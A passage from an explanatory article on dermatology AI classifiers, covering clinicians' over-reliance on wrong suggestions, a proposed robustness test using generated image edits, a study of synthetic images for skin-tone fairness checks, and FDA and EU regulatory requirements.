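The effect in practice depends on how often the system is wrong. The inexperienced group's accuracy would be about 62% if 30% of the suggestions were wrong, as in the last 40 cases, but about 77% if only 5% were. An artifact that makes a normally reliable classifier fail is particularly bad, because the doctor has learned to trust the classifier.

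*Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomised study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw systematically biased AI predictions. It also notes that the FDA has approved AI devices for skin cancer screening in primary care, where users are often not dermatologists.

Good advice, however, helps the same people most. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with and without the AI system PanDerm. PanDerm raised their accuracy from 0.69 to 0.80, and the least competent group gained the most. PanDerm alone scored 0.81, so the clinicians added nothing measurable to its accuracy on these images. The experiment didn't test whether they would have noticed a failure caused by ink or a ruler. Doctors should be more likely to notice such failures if they record their own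 diagnosis before seeing the classifier's.

### A test before deployment

A developer could combine the methods from the earlier experiments into one test:

1. Choose the alterations from the clinic's own images, such as its rulers, ink, phones and scanner settings. Fix the classifier's threshold and the highest acceptable failure rate before seeing any results.
2. Run each original image and its identity reconstruction through the classifier. If the reconstruction alone changes many predictions, the generator isn't good enough for the test.
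3. Make paired edits that add or remove one feature at a time, using the same noise and settings as the reconstruction. Report changes in each direction separately.
4. Run the same images through a comparison classifier trained without the suspected shortcut, as Pérez-García and colleagues did with X-rays. If both classifiers fail, the edit itself is suspect.
5. Have several specialists diagnose originals, reconstructions and edits in random order, without knowing which is which. Repeat some unaltered images to measure how often the specialists disagree with themselves.
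6. Report sensitivity and specificity separately for each skin tone, with the number of patients in each group.
7. Confirm the main findings on real pairs, such as photographs of a lesion before and after marking it, or full and accelerated scans of the same patient.

The main result can then be a single ratio:

failure rate = N_wrong / N_valid

N_valid is the number of edited images for which the classifier was right about both the original and the reconstruction, and the specialists gave the edited image the same diagnosis as the original. N_wrong is the number of these edited images that the classifier gets wrong. This keeps bad edits and changed diagnoses out of the failure rate, but studies should also report the share of images excluded alongside it. Even if the classifier made no errors on 300 valid images from different patients, its true failure rate could still be about 1%.

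Generated images can't replace real ones for the comparison by skin tone. In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to create 81,600 melanoma images, divided equally by sex, age and skin type. They ran these and a set of real images through three classifiers and concluded that the two sets produced similar patterns.

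The results for skin type are less encouraging. On the generated images, the classifier MelaNet was most sensitive for the darkest skin type and least sensitive for type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. On the real images, it was most sensitive for the lightest type and least sensitive for type V. The generated skin also didn't get steadily darker when the prompt asked for darker types. A developer who relied on the generated images would have looked for low sensitivity in the wrong group of patients, although small numbers of real images may explain part of the disagreement.

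### What regulators require

In the US, companies generally need FDA authorisation to sell diagnostic software as a medical device. The law also requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. In January 2025 the FDA published nonbinding draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which recommends reporting results for subgroups of patients. Its list of security risks to consider includes inputs designed to make a model err.

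In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform reliably and repeatably in its intended use. The AI Act will add more specific duties for high-risk systems, which include medical AI that needs an outside assessment before sale. These systems will have to be robust to errors and, where appropriate, protected against adversarial examples. Their design will also have to help users stay aware that they may rely too much on AI output. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

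None of these rules sets a maximum failure rate for images with rulers or ink, or requires testing on images with generated edits. Developers have to decide which alterations are foreseeable and defend that choice to the regulator or outside assessor. The vision-language models in Güler and colleagues' test aren't certified for clinical decisions, so a patient who asks one about a mole gets an answer from a model that no regulator has assessed for that use.
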